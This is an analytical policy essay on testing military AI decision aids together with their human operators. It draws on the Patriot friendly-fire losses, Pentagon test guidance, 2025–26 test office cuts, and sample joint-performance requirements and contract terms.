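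British investigators thought the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at under ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Even so, the operators had done what the Army trained them to do, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command found they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

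The F/A-18 was lost after a change of procedure. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the first shootdown, units kept their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile's own seeker found the F/A-18. The standby rule was a safeguard, but in combination with automatic mode it created a new way to fire by mistake.

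The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, the air defense systems shared too little information, and Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software suited a different kind of war. Largely automatic operation makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 friendly flights. The board called for more operator control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

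Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to Hawley. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Under early guidance, units were not to use automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War. Evidence that the mode's logic suited Safeguard's mission, or that Patriot could hit missiles, was little help in judging whether a crew could use the mode safely among friendly aircraft.

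The unit that failed was therefore the crew with its procedures. The Tornado's loss could also be blamed on a component, since British investigators concluded, probably correctly, that a working transponder would have prevented it. But this identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises, so a realistic test of the crew would have included friendly aircraft whose transponders didn't respond.

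An ordinary joint trial might still have missed the problem. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and no field trial includes that many aircraft. Testers would have had to stage the dangerous cases, for example by having a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descend toward a battery. During a later trial of upgraded Patriot software, Hawley and his colleagues did see friendly-fire incidents similar to those in Iraq, and far too often.

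Army evaluators concluded from that trial that the upgraded software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software barely addressed the problem. The evaluators could require a program manager to plan equipment fixes, but they believed they had no authority to require a plan for fixing training from the commands responsible for it. If a service accepts a crew with its procedures, someone needs the authority to withhold acceptance until the training is fixed too.

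Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and felt that events had proved him right. But the Defense Science Board and the British investigators also criticized how crews learned to trust the system, so the main finding doesn't depend on his account.

### What component tests are for

The strongest argument against accepting whole crews is that component tests are cheaper and show where a fault lies. Helmer and colleagues acknowledge that AI usually needs a great many test cases, whereas people can work through only a few, and that most trials would get tens of participants at best. A dozen analysts can't cover every combination of weather, terrain and vehicle, so component tests have to provide that breadth.

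Tests of the model alone can't measure how well the team performs, as Teams A and B showed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* lists four conditions a team must meet to do better than the person or the AI alone. People have to understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. Tests of the model alone can't establish whether a team meets any of these conditions.

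A service should still require components to pass their own tests before the joint trial, but it has to choose the pass mark carefully. An 85 percent accuracy requirement would reject the imagery aid at its lower cut-off, where the AI alone scores 84 percent but the team scores 93 percent if the analyst has time to check. A minimum recall for each kind of terrain would be a better requirement for a product whose false alarms an analyst can catch.

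Testers can also use component tests to choose which images to give the analysts. If the model often mislabels trucks under snow, the joint trial needs many such images, because those are the errors that analysts have to catch. Testers must then weight the results back to the mix expected on missions, or the overall score will be misleading. The Army had this kind of information about Patriot's misclassifications and could have built crew tests around it.

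After a poor joint result, component tests help find the cause. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report from a University of Maryland research center, recommends measuring the components, how well they work together and how well they fit the user. If the imagery aid's labels were as accurate in the joint trial as on the test set, testers can look beyond the model and check whether the labels arrived late, whether analysts noticed them and whether the training explained when to doubt them.

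### Crews that differ and rotate

Because analysts leave and are replaced, an acceptance that covered only the individuals in the trial would soon be worthless. A service can instead accept the aid for a defined population, such as analysts who have passed the standard course, have at least six months' experience and handle one feed each. The analysts in the trial are then a sample of that population, and the acceptance covers any newcomer who belongs to it. American law already suggests this approach, because its definition of operational testing refers to use in combat by "typical military users." Whether a company should be liable for results that depend partly on the service's training is a separate question for the contract.

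The definition has to match the people who will do the work. In 2017 Hawley wrote that Patriot operators still didn't stay in their jobs long enough to become truly proficient. A trial with long-serving experts would have tested people whom most units didn't have. If participants are poorly prepared, however, testers can't tell whether a low score comes from the product or from lack of practice. Planners sometimes make up for weak crews by scripting the events more tightly, as Hawley saw during the later Patriot trial, but then testers learn little about the product or the crew. Testers should check beforehand that participants meet the standard that the service will maintain in the field, and should not train them far beyond it.

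Differences between analysts also affect what the service is accepting. Imagine that eight analysts try each of two aids and get these scores out of 100:

| Aid | Scores of the eight analysts | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| X | 86, 87, 88, 88, 88, 88, 89, 90 | 88 |
| Y | 74, 80, 86, 90, 92, 93, 94, 95 | 88 |

The two aids have the same mean score. But two of the analysts using Y score no higher than 80, which is what the analyst in the running example scores with no aid. If analysts work night shifts alone, a commander will on some nights depend on the one who scores 74. Some of this spread may be due to chance, depending on the size of the trial, but the service needs to see the spread before it decides.

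The service might still choose Y because five of the eight analysts score 90 or more. It might also require each analyst to pass a short test with the aid before working alone, in which case the acceptance would cover only analysts who pass. If two in eight fail, the service has to train eight people to fill six posts. A unit that skips the test to fill a shift is using the aid outside the terms of its acceptance.

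## What Pentagon test guidance asks about the human operator

Pentagon rules direct testers to study a system's operators, but they don't specify whether a service should base acceptance on the model alone or on the model with its operators. The general instruction on operational testing already calls for typical users in the test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds binding procedures for systems that contain AI. The department has also issued two nonbinding guidebooks for developmental testers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

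Which of the three documents applies depends on the product:

| Document | Status | Imagery aid | Assistant built on a language model | Uncrewed vehicle that works with a crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding, for operational tests | Covered | Excluded | Covered, unless it uses an excluded type of AI |
| AI guidebook | Advice, for developmental tests | Covered | Mostly left to later editions | Its AI components are covered |
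| Autonomy guidebook | Advice, mainly for developmental tests | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |

### What the manual requires

The manual took effect in December 2024 and applies to every acquisition pathway, including the one for software. Each program's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, meaning how well people and the machine work together. The test agency must also collect data on several questions about the operator:

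- Can users predict and interpret what the system does, including when it is outside the conditions it was built for?
- Can they recognize unexpected behavior and react to it before it harms the mission?
- Do they have confidence in the system, and can they interpret its decisions?
- Is the system easy to use, and do users get adequate instructions and support?
- Is the human-machine team effective and suitable for the mission?

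The Army failed to examine the question about unexpected behavior with Patriot crews. This manual would require a test agency to do so.

The list is less helpful with the opposite error, which is overruling correct labels. In the terms used earlier, the item on recognizing unexpected behavior concerns *c*, the share of the AI's wrong labels that the analyst corrects. No item directly concerns *k*, the share of correct labels that she leaves alone, although the one about confidence comes close. A test agency could work through every item and still overlook an analyst who keeps overruling correct labels, which usually does more harm than missing wrong ones when the AI is accurate.

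The Department of Defense manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could include mental effort and signs of strain. Their stated purpose is to inform the system's development, so a poor result might lead to a redesign but wouldn't by itself count against fielding.

### No minimum score for the team

The manual sets no threshold for joint performance and names no baseline, such as the analyst without the aid, that the team has to beat. A single number would be odd in a manual that covers everything from imagery software to missile defense. The department could have ordered each program to set its own joint threshold, but it did not.

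The closest the guidance comes to a pass mark is for the model, which may be repeatedly trained and checked during testing until it meets the program's performance requirements. The guidance has no similar provision for retraining the operators or redesigning the screen until the human-machine team reaches a required score.

The manual's wording on accuracy is ambiguous. One of its measures of human-machine integration is how often the "DoD system" performs its tasks correctly, and a nearby item counts the human as part of that system. A reader could take the two items together to require joint accuracy. But the Department of Defense glossary defines accuracy as how often the model alone is right on a given set of data, so a program office that prefers the cheaper test can cite the glossary. "Workload" could also be misread. In this list it means how much work the system can handle, whereas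 a human factors specialist would normally use it to mean how hard the operator has to work.

The test strategy must also include model metrics. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall, but no equivalent score for the human-machine team. Its two examples of how to judge whether a test is adequate are how far the test images differ from the training images and how closely they match real operations. Neither covers how many operators take part or how much they vary. These are only examples, so an agency can add its own.

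Suppose two program offices buy the imagery aid, and both have analysts like Team A's. The first office lets twelve analysts use the aid for two days, asks whether they found it usable and predictable, and reports the AI's 90 percent accuracy on images the company has never seen. The second office records the AI's label and the analyst's final answer for every vehicle and finds that the team scores 85.8 percent. Both offices have a teaming evaluation strategy and can plausibly claim to have followed the manual. Only the second office can tell the official who decides on fielding that the analysts make the results less accurate than the aid's own labels. Even then, the manual doesn't make that a reason to reject the aid.

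Testers who want more than this can press for a joint threshold before a company signs a contract, because the manual requires each program's test working group to inform its requirements, requests for proposals and contracts. The group should also ask for logs of what the analyst saw and did, since nobody can calculate *k* and *c* without them. The manual's list of things to obtain through the contract covers training data, models, technical documents and access to the developer's computing environment. It doesn't mention operator logs, although the list is open-ended.

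Programs on the oversight list need approval from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to depart from the manual. For other programs, the manual names no outside official to approve exceptions and leaves the heads of the services and agencies responsible for following the procedures.

### The types of AI that the manual excludes

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, because the department considers its testing methods the most mature. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It is due for an update once testing methods for those types are as mature.

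The guidance covers the imagery aid because it is a supervised classifier. It does not cover the language model that helped to generate targets in the Maven Smart System, although the general rules on operational testing should still apply to such a tool. This gap is unfortunate because, as the British medical trial showed, joint testing matters a great deal for a product whose accuracy depends on what the operator types.

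The exclusion is reasonable in part because, if the department required unproven methods, a product could pass a test that meant very little, and the pass would look official. This justifies caution about methods such as automated scoring of a model's free-text answers, but it is a weaker argument for leaving out the human part. Testing that part takes effort but no new science. A tester can give forty officers a planning problem with a known solution, let half of them use the assistant, and count how many in each group solve it.

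### Advice to developmental testers

The Department of Defense AI guidebook, published in February 2025, urges programs to bring testers in early. It recommends that testers help check whether a requirement is testable in principle and whether anyone could build a workable test program for it. It also lists human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, among the areas where early testing avoids costly rework. If testers discover during development that analysts can't tell when to doubt the labels, the company can still change the screen, whereas the design has usually settled by the time of an operational test.

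The guidebook has a chapter on test strategy frameworks from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's AI office. Part of it covers human systems integration, the engineering discipline that fits a system to the people who operate, maintain and support it. A table there lists actions to include in a test strategy for each of a range of human systems integration concepts. Manual 5000.101 makes the AI office responsible for guidance on how to test AI and how to define testable requirements for it. The actions in the table are only recommendations, and later editions of the guidebook are to cover generative AI more fully.

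The autonomy guidebook, from September 2025, discusses teaming in more detail, but it covers systems that act physically in the world and excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". The imagery aid is one of these, but its testers could still use the advice. When a person makes each decision, the guidebook recommends concentrating on whether the interface communicates the system's recommendation clearly enough for an informed choice. When a person only supervises, it recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. It suggests measuring accuracy, response time and how well the team carried out the commander's intent, and testing at different levels of stress, workload and fatigue.

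The summary of the Department of Defense autonomy guidebook describes the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what people contribute in a complicated operation with many connected systems. Measures of trust, role clarity and situational awareness (how well someone perceives and understands what is going on) need heavy investment before testers can rely on them. Testers also often can't see enough of a system's internal status to compare how rival designs trade off human, machine and team performance.

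The immaturity of some measures is a reason to start with joint criteria where the right answers are known. For the imagery aid, counting how many vehicles an analyst classifies correctly is no less mature than counting how many the AI does. A program manager could reasonably prefer algorithm accuracy to measures of trust and shared awareness, because a service shouldn't fail a product on a measure that its own experts call immature. That objection is also stronger for battle management than for imagery, because experienced officers may disagree about what the right decision was.

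### The MYSTIC DEPOT solicitation

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", a system that runs any vendor's AI through set tasks and scores the results. Their announcement of the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, came closer to a joint criterion than any of these documents. As quoted by defense journalist Michael Peck, it calls for evaluators to assess whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". This is a test for human-AI synergy, a higher standard than human augmentation.

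DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reports that experts would use the harness to assess workload, usability and mission performance with people alone, with the AI alone and with both together. It would also simulate failing networks and operational stress, launch attacks on the AI, and run on classified systems cut off from other networks. The government plans to use it across many programs. That could remove one of the main practical objections to joint trials, because each program office would no longer have to build its own test setup.

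Companies could also propose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026), these have to resist gaming and include fair baselines from open models. Such baselines are useful for comparing models, but testers still need the human-only runs to tell whether an analyst does better with the aid than without it.

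The solicitation also asks for continuous assessment of new models as companies release them, which joint trials can't easily provide. Software can run the AI-only tests overnight, while the team tests need fresh analysts or fresh images each time. An official in a hurry will have the AI-only score first and will be tempted to rely on it.

Companies had less than two weeks to respond, until March 24. The Defense Innovation Unit doesn't seem to have announced an award since then. Even a working harness would only produce the three scores, and someone would still have to decide what team score is good enough.

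### A smaller test office

Much of the manual's wording allows either a thorough joint trial or a token one. For programs on the oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require a thorough one when approving the test plan. How often the director does so depends partly on whether the director's staff have the time and knowledge to spot a weak plan.

The cuts of May 2025 made that harder. A breakdown by GAO shows how unevenly the office has recovered:

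| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (added here) | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 column adds up to 89, but the office had 126 posts before the cuts, so the breakdown probably leaves out some posts that no longer exist. Cyber has almost recovered, but the land branch, which would presumably handle a target recognition aid for an Army vehicle, has about a quarter of its former posts.

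Military Times reports that the office also abolished two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The office issued Manual 5000.101 and is supposed to extend it to generative AI, and that directorate seems the most obvious place to do the work.

The oversight list also shrank, but by less than the staff. Its 173 programs amount to nearly four for each authorized post in January 2026, up from about two before the cuts, or three if the starting figure was 89. These ratios are crude because they count managers and support staff as well as the action officers who follow individual programs. But they fit the action officers' reports to GAO that they had taken on more programs, often outside their own fields. Such an officer may have time to confirm that a plan includes a teaming strategy, but not to check whether its eight analysts are typical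 or whether the comparison is fair.

The order also ended contractor support, including from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that stores the Pentagon's test data and helps analyze it. According to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), action officers had no access to that central data store for about two months.

To justify the cuts, Hegseth wrote in his order that an internal review had found the office performing "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowing the delivery of good equipment to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He projected savings of $300 million a year. His argument has some merit. The services' own agencies still run the operational tests, another layer of review takes time, and an analyst who waits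 an extra year for a useful aid makes mistakes during that year that the aid could have prevented. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes but also reduced its capacity for oversight.

Former defense officials told the magazine that the Pentagon risked losing a critical independent check. A service's test agency belongs to the service that wants the product, so an outside reviewer can be useful even when it looks at the same data as the agency. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganization "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it.

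In the August letter, members of the Senate and House armed services committees asked what analysis supported the savings estimate and the decision to cut staff. Congress had also ordered a report on how the reorganization affected testing, but the department missed the deadline and still hadn't delivered it by May 2026. Hegseth's claim of redundancy is hard to check without that report, though its absence doesn't show that the cuts were wrong. The people who ended the reviews should have to show that they were unnecessary.

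The public can also see less of the test office's work now. According to Senator Warren's office, all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. Without those reports, outsiders can no longer read there what operational testers found, and it is hard to know whether the director's staff take the manual's questions about operators seriously or treat them as a formality.

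Testers don't always hear from operators regularly, either. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including that test plans contain agreements with end users on how they will give testers continuing feedback. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, that the Navy adopt such agreements. By August 2026 the department had carried out none of the 13, according to the letter. Testers who talk to users regularly are more likely to know what a normal workload looks like and which operators are typical, though user feedback doesn't replace a joint score.

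### The Pentagon's responsible AI staff

The AI office's Responsible AI Division might have made up for some of this. According to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, officials said the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. But most of its posts were empty in February 2026, when the department reported 378 uses of AI.

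Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April 2026. The working council that shares advice among the services and agencies did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, which is one of the gaps in the test manual. Four of the organizations involved said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the break. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the newspaper that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations, which is the kind of knowledge Team B's analyst has about her aid.

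GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. GAO selected the ten projects, and some were at an early stage, so the results don't represent all 378. They are also only indirect evidence about joint performance, since a team could ignore the principles and still test its operators well. The answers about requirements are the most worrying, because testers have little to enforce later if the requirements omit the operator at the start.

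The department's January 2026 AI strategy mainly demands speed, but it also calls for metrics that assess what new AI does for the mission. Joint performance would be a reasonable choice, though someone has to write test plans that measure it. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that the department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. Officials in the AI office had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a restructuring.

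## Writing a joint-performance requirement that can be tested

Suppose the program office buying the imagery aid writes a one-sentence requirement: "The AI shall classify vehicles with 90% accuracy." The aid in the running example passes, but no analyst takes part in the test.

A testable joint requirement needs nine fields: the operators and their training hours, the task, the conditions, the measure, the baseline, the threshold and margin, the confidence level, the number of operators, and the software version. Requirements documents for military AI are rarely public, so the example developed here is invented and its numbers are illustrative.

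### What each field prevents

If the requirement doesn't define the operators, each side can pick people who suit it. A contractor might offer former analysts from its own staff, and a hurried program office might use whoever is free that week. Specifying training hours matters as much, because a contractor could coach the trial's participants for two weeks while units later get an afternoon. The score would then reflect analysts with more training than those in any unit.

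"Classify vehicles" is a vague task. It could mean labeling a still picture with one truck in the middle, or watching live video and reporting each vehicle before it leaves the frame. Suppose 100 vehicles cross the screen, and the analyst notices 85 and classifies 80 correctly. Her accuracy is 94 percent on the vehicles she noticed and 80 percent on all 100. A commander needs the 80 percent figure, but a company with a threshold to meet would rather report 94.

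Light, clutter, workload, enemy deception and a poor data link can all change a team's score, so the requirement needs to specify them. Otherwise the trial will probably use clear daytime video, because that is the easiest to arrange. An average over mixed conditions can still conceal poor performance in one of them. A team that gets 95 percent of 80 daytime vehicles right and 60 percent of 20 night ones scores 88 percent overall, so the requirement also needs a minimum score for night.

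The requirement has to measure the accuracy of the analyst's final report, since "accuracy" alone could refer to the AI's label. It should also count missed military vehicles separately.

Without a baseline for unaided performance, an aid that makes analysts perform worse can still pass. If the footage is easy, analysts might score 92 percent without the aid and 89 percent with it, which would still meet an 88 percent threshold. Testers can catch this by having the same analysts work on comparable footage without the aid.

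Fixing a margin, the largest acceptable shortfall in performance with the aid, before the test prevents a dispute over the result. Suppose analysts find 85 percent of military vehicles without the aid and 84 percent with it. If no margin was set, the program office will call this a tie while the aid's critics call it a loss.

Luck also affects any score from a limited number of vehicles. If the threshold is 88 percent and the test uses 100 vehicles, each an independent trial, a team whose true accuracy is 85 percent would score 88 or more about one time in four, and a team whose true accuracy is 90 percent would fail about one time in five. At 90 percent confidence, testers set the passing score high enough that a team at or below the threshold would reach it no more than one time in ten. The company will then want a trial large enough that a good product is likely to pass.

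Adding vehicles to the trial can't make up for testing too few analysts. If two analysts each judge a thousand vehicles, the service gets a precise score for those two but little idea of how the next analyst will do. Finally, if the requirement doesn't name the software version, the company can run one version in the trial and ship another.

The rewritten requirement looks like this:

| Field | Requirement for the imagery aid |
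|---|---|
| Operators and training | Analysts who have passed the standard imagery course, have at least six months' experience and have had 16 hours of training on the aid |
| Task | Watch one live drone feed and report each vehicle as military or civilian within 20 seconds; an unreported vehicle counts as an error |
| Conditions | Four-hour shifts in ordinary civilian traffic, with one vehicle in five at night, one in ten camouflaged or a decoy, and the video link interrupted for a tenth of the time |
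| Measure | Share of all vehicles that the analyst reports correctly, and share of military vehicles that she finds |
| Baseline | The same analysts on comparable footage, with their unit's current equipment and no aid |
| Threshold and margin | At least 88 percent of all vehicles correct, at least 75 percent at night, and at least 5 points above the baseline; military vehicles found no more than 2 points below the baseline |
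| Confidence level | 90 percent for each result |
| Number of operators | At least 20, drawn at random from three units |
| Software version | Version 4.2, with the cut-off and display settings that units will receive |

This requirement gives the company more freedom than the one-sentence version did, even though a program manager may think it far too detailed. It doesn't specify how well the AI has to perform alone, so the company could, for example, offer the aid at its lower cut-off. The original requirement would have ruled that out, even for analysts with time to check the alerts.

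### Where the text goes

The requirements document should contain the joint threshold, even if it leaves out most of the detail. For a large traditional program, this is a capability development document, which sets the program's "key performance parameters". A software program may have only a capability needs statement, which describes needs "at a high level", according to the Department of Defense manual *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024). Either document has room for a one-sentence threshold, and the remaining fields can go in the documents that follow from it.

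| Document | Text for the imagery aid |
|---|---|
| Requirements document | "Trained analysts using the aid shall classify at least 88 percent of vehicles correctly, and at least 5 points more than without it." |
| Test and evaluation master plan, or test strategy | All nine fields, with the joint threshold tied to the fielding decision |
| Request for proposals | The nine fields, the scoring rule and the kinds of footage, but none of the footage itself |
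| Contract | Separate clauses for the AI's labels and the joint result, the 16-hour course, operator logs and access for testers |

DAU's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a guide from the university that trains Pentagon acquisition staff, calls for the test plan to include the thresholds set in the requirements document. If those thresholds cover only the AI, the test plan probably will too. The guide's outline has headings for operational users and for personnel and training, but a writer can fill them in without setting a threshold for the users' performance.

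The Department of Defense manual has a place for most of the nine fields. For each test event, the strategy must describe the system's configuration, the operators present, the environment, the threats and the sample size. Where appropriate, it must also give the confidence level and the statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. Another part lists the units and operators needed and their training. The unaided baseline is the field without an obvious place. The nearest item is a comparison with any older system, but a list of new features would satisfy that requirement.

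The strategy also contains a table, the integrated decision support key, that shows what a system must achieve before the program moves to its next decision. The joint threshold needs a line in that table beside the decision to field. If the threshold appears only in the description of a test event, the program office can report that the event took place as planned even if the analysts scored badly.

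The analysts' aided accuracy belongs under "effectiveness", because correct reports are the whole purpose of the aid. A program office might mistakenly put it under "suitability", where the manual places workload, usability, situational awareness and trust.

For programs that are not on the oversight list, the milestone decision authority must approve the test strategy before operational testing can begin. The same official later decides whether to field the system, so anyone who wants a joint threshold should persuade that official early. They can cite the manual's rule that planners must decide how much independent testing a program needs. The manual's suggested factors include the quality of the requirements and the degree of user engagement, so a one-sentence requirement about the AI is a good argument for more independent testing.

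The request for proposals must include an early version of the test strategy, so companies can learn before they bid that analysts' scores will count. The contract must give testers access to the company's test plans, test data and facilities, and to the data used to train the AI. It must also cover the company's plans for fixing serious faults found in government testing. Operator logs are missing from this manual's list of access rights too, so the program office has to add them.

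*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new testing concerns. It also advises program offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators, because technical measures may not track performance in operations. That is good advice during development, but revising metrics can cause trouble once payment depends on the result. The contract should fix the joint measure when it is signed and let the two sides revise the supporting measures.

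### The reforms of November 2025

Hegseth announced acquisition reforms on November 7, 2025. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), by the law firm Covington, explains that one memorandum renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System and placed it on a "wartime footing". The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists that memorandum alongside Feinberg's memorandum on joint requirements. Feinberg's memorandum matters more for how a service words a requirement.

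Feinberg's memorandum gave the Joint Staff 120 days to withdraw the manuals for the old requirements process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The Department of War also told officials to remove references to JCIDS from acquisition policy. The December 2024 test manual directs planners to JCIDS documents for a program's requirements, so a program office that uses that edition has to substitute whatever requirements documents its service now produces.

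The services also had to review their own requirements processes. Their first findings were due within 180 days of the memorandum and their detailed plans up to 90 days later, which puts the last deadline in early August 2026. The review's goals include giving acquisition officials more flexibility to trade performance for speed, lower cost or newer technology, and removing reviews, documents and certifications that add little value.

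A service can now adopt or drop a standard joint-performance clause for all its decision aids without asking the joint council. A trial with 20 analysts is slow and expensive, so an official with a deadline may well put it on the list of low-value steps. The few requirements that still go to the Joint Staff get 15 days and a single round of comments, so reviewers have little time to notice when a requirement doesn't define the operator.

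In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), a service official asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The official worried about whether new systems would be useful to the rest of the joint force. The same question applies to an aid that reaches units early but makes their analysts less accurate.

The memorandum also asks the services to accommodate "buy-before-build" and experiments that come before a requirement. It creates a Mission Engineering and Integration Activity to run experiments on high-priority problems with companies and the services, and to use the results to refine requirements. Under these provisions, a service could test its own analysts with and without a commercial aid and base the threshold on their scores. Officials might then set the threshold at whatever their favorite product achieved,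 but they can reduce that risk by deciding before the experiment how much improvement would justify buying anything.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* reports two other proposals in a draft of the acquisition memorandum. Programs would keep at least two sources for critical content until initial production. If that meant two competing imagery aids, a program could test both with the same analysts and compare them with the same unaided results, so testing the second would cost much less. The draft also proposed "accredited test pipelines", which would allow continuous updates without revalidating the entire system. With frequent updates, a requirement written for version 4.2 also needs a rule for deciding when version 4.3 must be retested with analysts.

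Program offices can't expect to find a good existing template. GAO found that the services' test policies generally reflected leading test practices no more than department-wide policy did. The acquisition and test strategies of the programs it reviewed didn't reflect those practices either.

### Can a company answer for the operators?

A joint-performance clause can penalize a company for the service's bad training, and the contract has to address that objection. The company also doesn't choose the analysts or set their shifts, and it can't replace them.

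But the company controls much of what makes analysts succeed or fail. It sets the cut-off, designs the screen and often writes the training. In the earlier example, a display that brightened the night images lowered Team B's result by six points without any change in personnel. A contract can reasonably hold the company to a joint result if it also holds the service to the conditions that the service controls.

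The contract should begin by separating the AI from the team. A component clause might require the AI's labels to find at least 85 percent of military vehicles on each kind of terrain, flag no more than one civilian vehicle in five, and appear within two seconds. The joint clause then refers to the table of nine fields. Together they give four possible outcomes:

| AI's labels | Joint result | Consequence |
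|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The service fields the aid and pays in full |
| Pass | Fail | The service doesn't field the aid but pays for the component; both sides use the logs to look for the cause before a retest |
| Fail | Pass | The service may waive the component clause, since the analysts are making up for the AI's weakness |
| Fail | Fail | The company repairs the AI at its own expense |

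Most disputes will arise when the labels pass but the joint result fails, because the company will blame the analysts and the service will blame the screen. A specified training package removes some of the grounds for this argument. The company supplies the 16-hour course, the service's instructors teach it, and both sides agree beforehand on a short test of whether an analyst has learned the material.

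The service should supply the analysts, because the company would pick good ones, but the company needs some protection against being given a weak group. The two sides could agree to start the trial only if the group's average score without the aid is between, say, 75 and 85 percent. If the average is lower, the service has to replace some of the analysts or train them further, and the company isn't to blame for the delay. Under the test manual, planners are already supposed to describe any entrance criteria for a test event, so this check needs no new procedure.

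A rehearsal would also be fair to the company. For the Department of Defense's business systems, *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) called for actual operators to run complete scenarios during developmental testing, both to collect data on how people and the system worked together and to reduce risk in the operational test. An imagery program could do the same with a dozen analysts while the company can still change the screen cheaply.

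The contract can also share the financial risk. The company could earn four-fifths of its final payment for passing the component clause and delivering the course, and the last fifth could depend on the joint result. If the service broke its own conditions, for example by giving each analyst two feeds, the company would receive the last fifth anyway. The service still shouldn't field the aid for analysts with two feeds, because nobody has shown that it works for them. When two companies compete with analysts from the same pool, poor training is likely to hurt both, so the loser can't easily blame it.

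These terms don't remove the objection completely. The logs can record that analysts overruled many correct labels, but not whether the screen or the course led them to do it. Some companies, especially small ones, may charge more for the risk or decline to bid. The contract also can't bind the commands that run the service's training, and in the Patriot case the Army's evaluators believed they had no authority over those commands either. The sensible compromise is to make every fielding decision, but only part of the payment, depend on the joint result. A service that can't get that into a contract can still run the joint trial at its own expense and decline to field the product.

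### Tuning the product to the test

Once a joint score is worth money, someone will look for ways to raise it without improving the product. The training course is the easiest place to start. Suppose the company learns that the AI makes mistakes in the trial footage only at night. It can teach analysts to accept every daytime label and judge night vehicles themselves. They will then perform like Team B's analyst and score 96.

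Suppose the AI still makes ten errors per hundred vehicles in the field, but they all occur by day, perhaps because of dust. An analyst who follows the rule accepts ten wrong labels among the 80 daytime vehicles. She judges the 20 night vehicles herself and gets 16 right, although the AI was right on all of them. Her score is 86, ten points below the trial result and four below what she would get by accepting every label.

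A good course should teach analysts where an aid fails, so testers can't forbid that, but they can make sure the lesson holds outside the trial. The company should have to hand over the final course before the test agency chooses the footage, and the agency should choose footage from several regions and seasons. If analysts correct many errors of the kind the course described and almost none of any other kind, they have learned a narrow rule.

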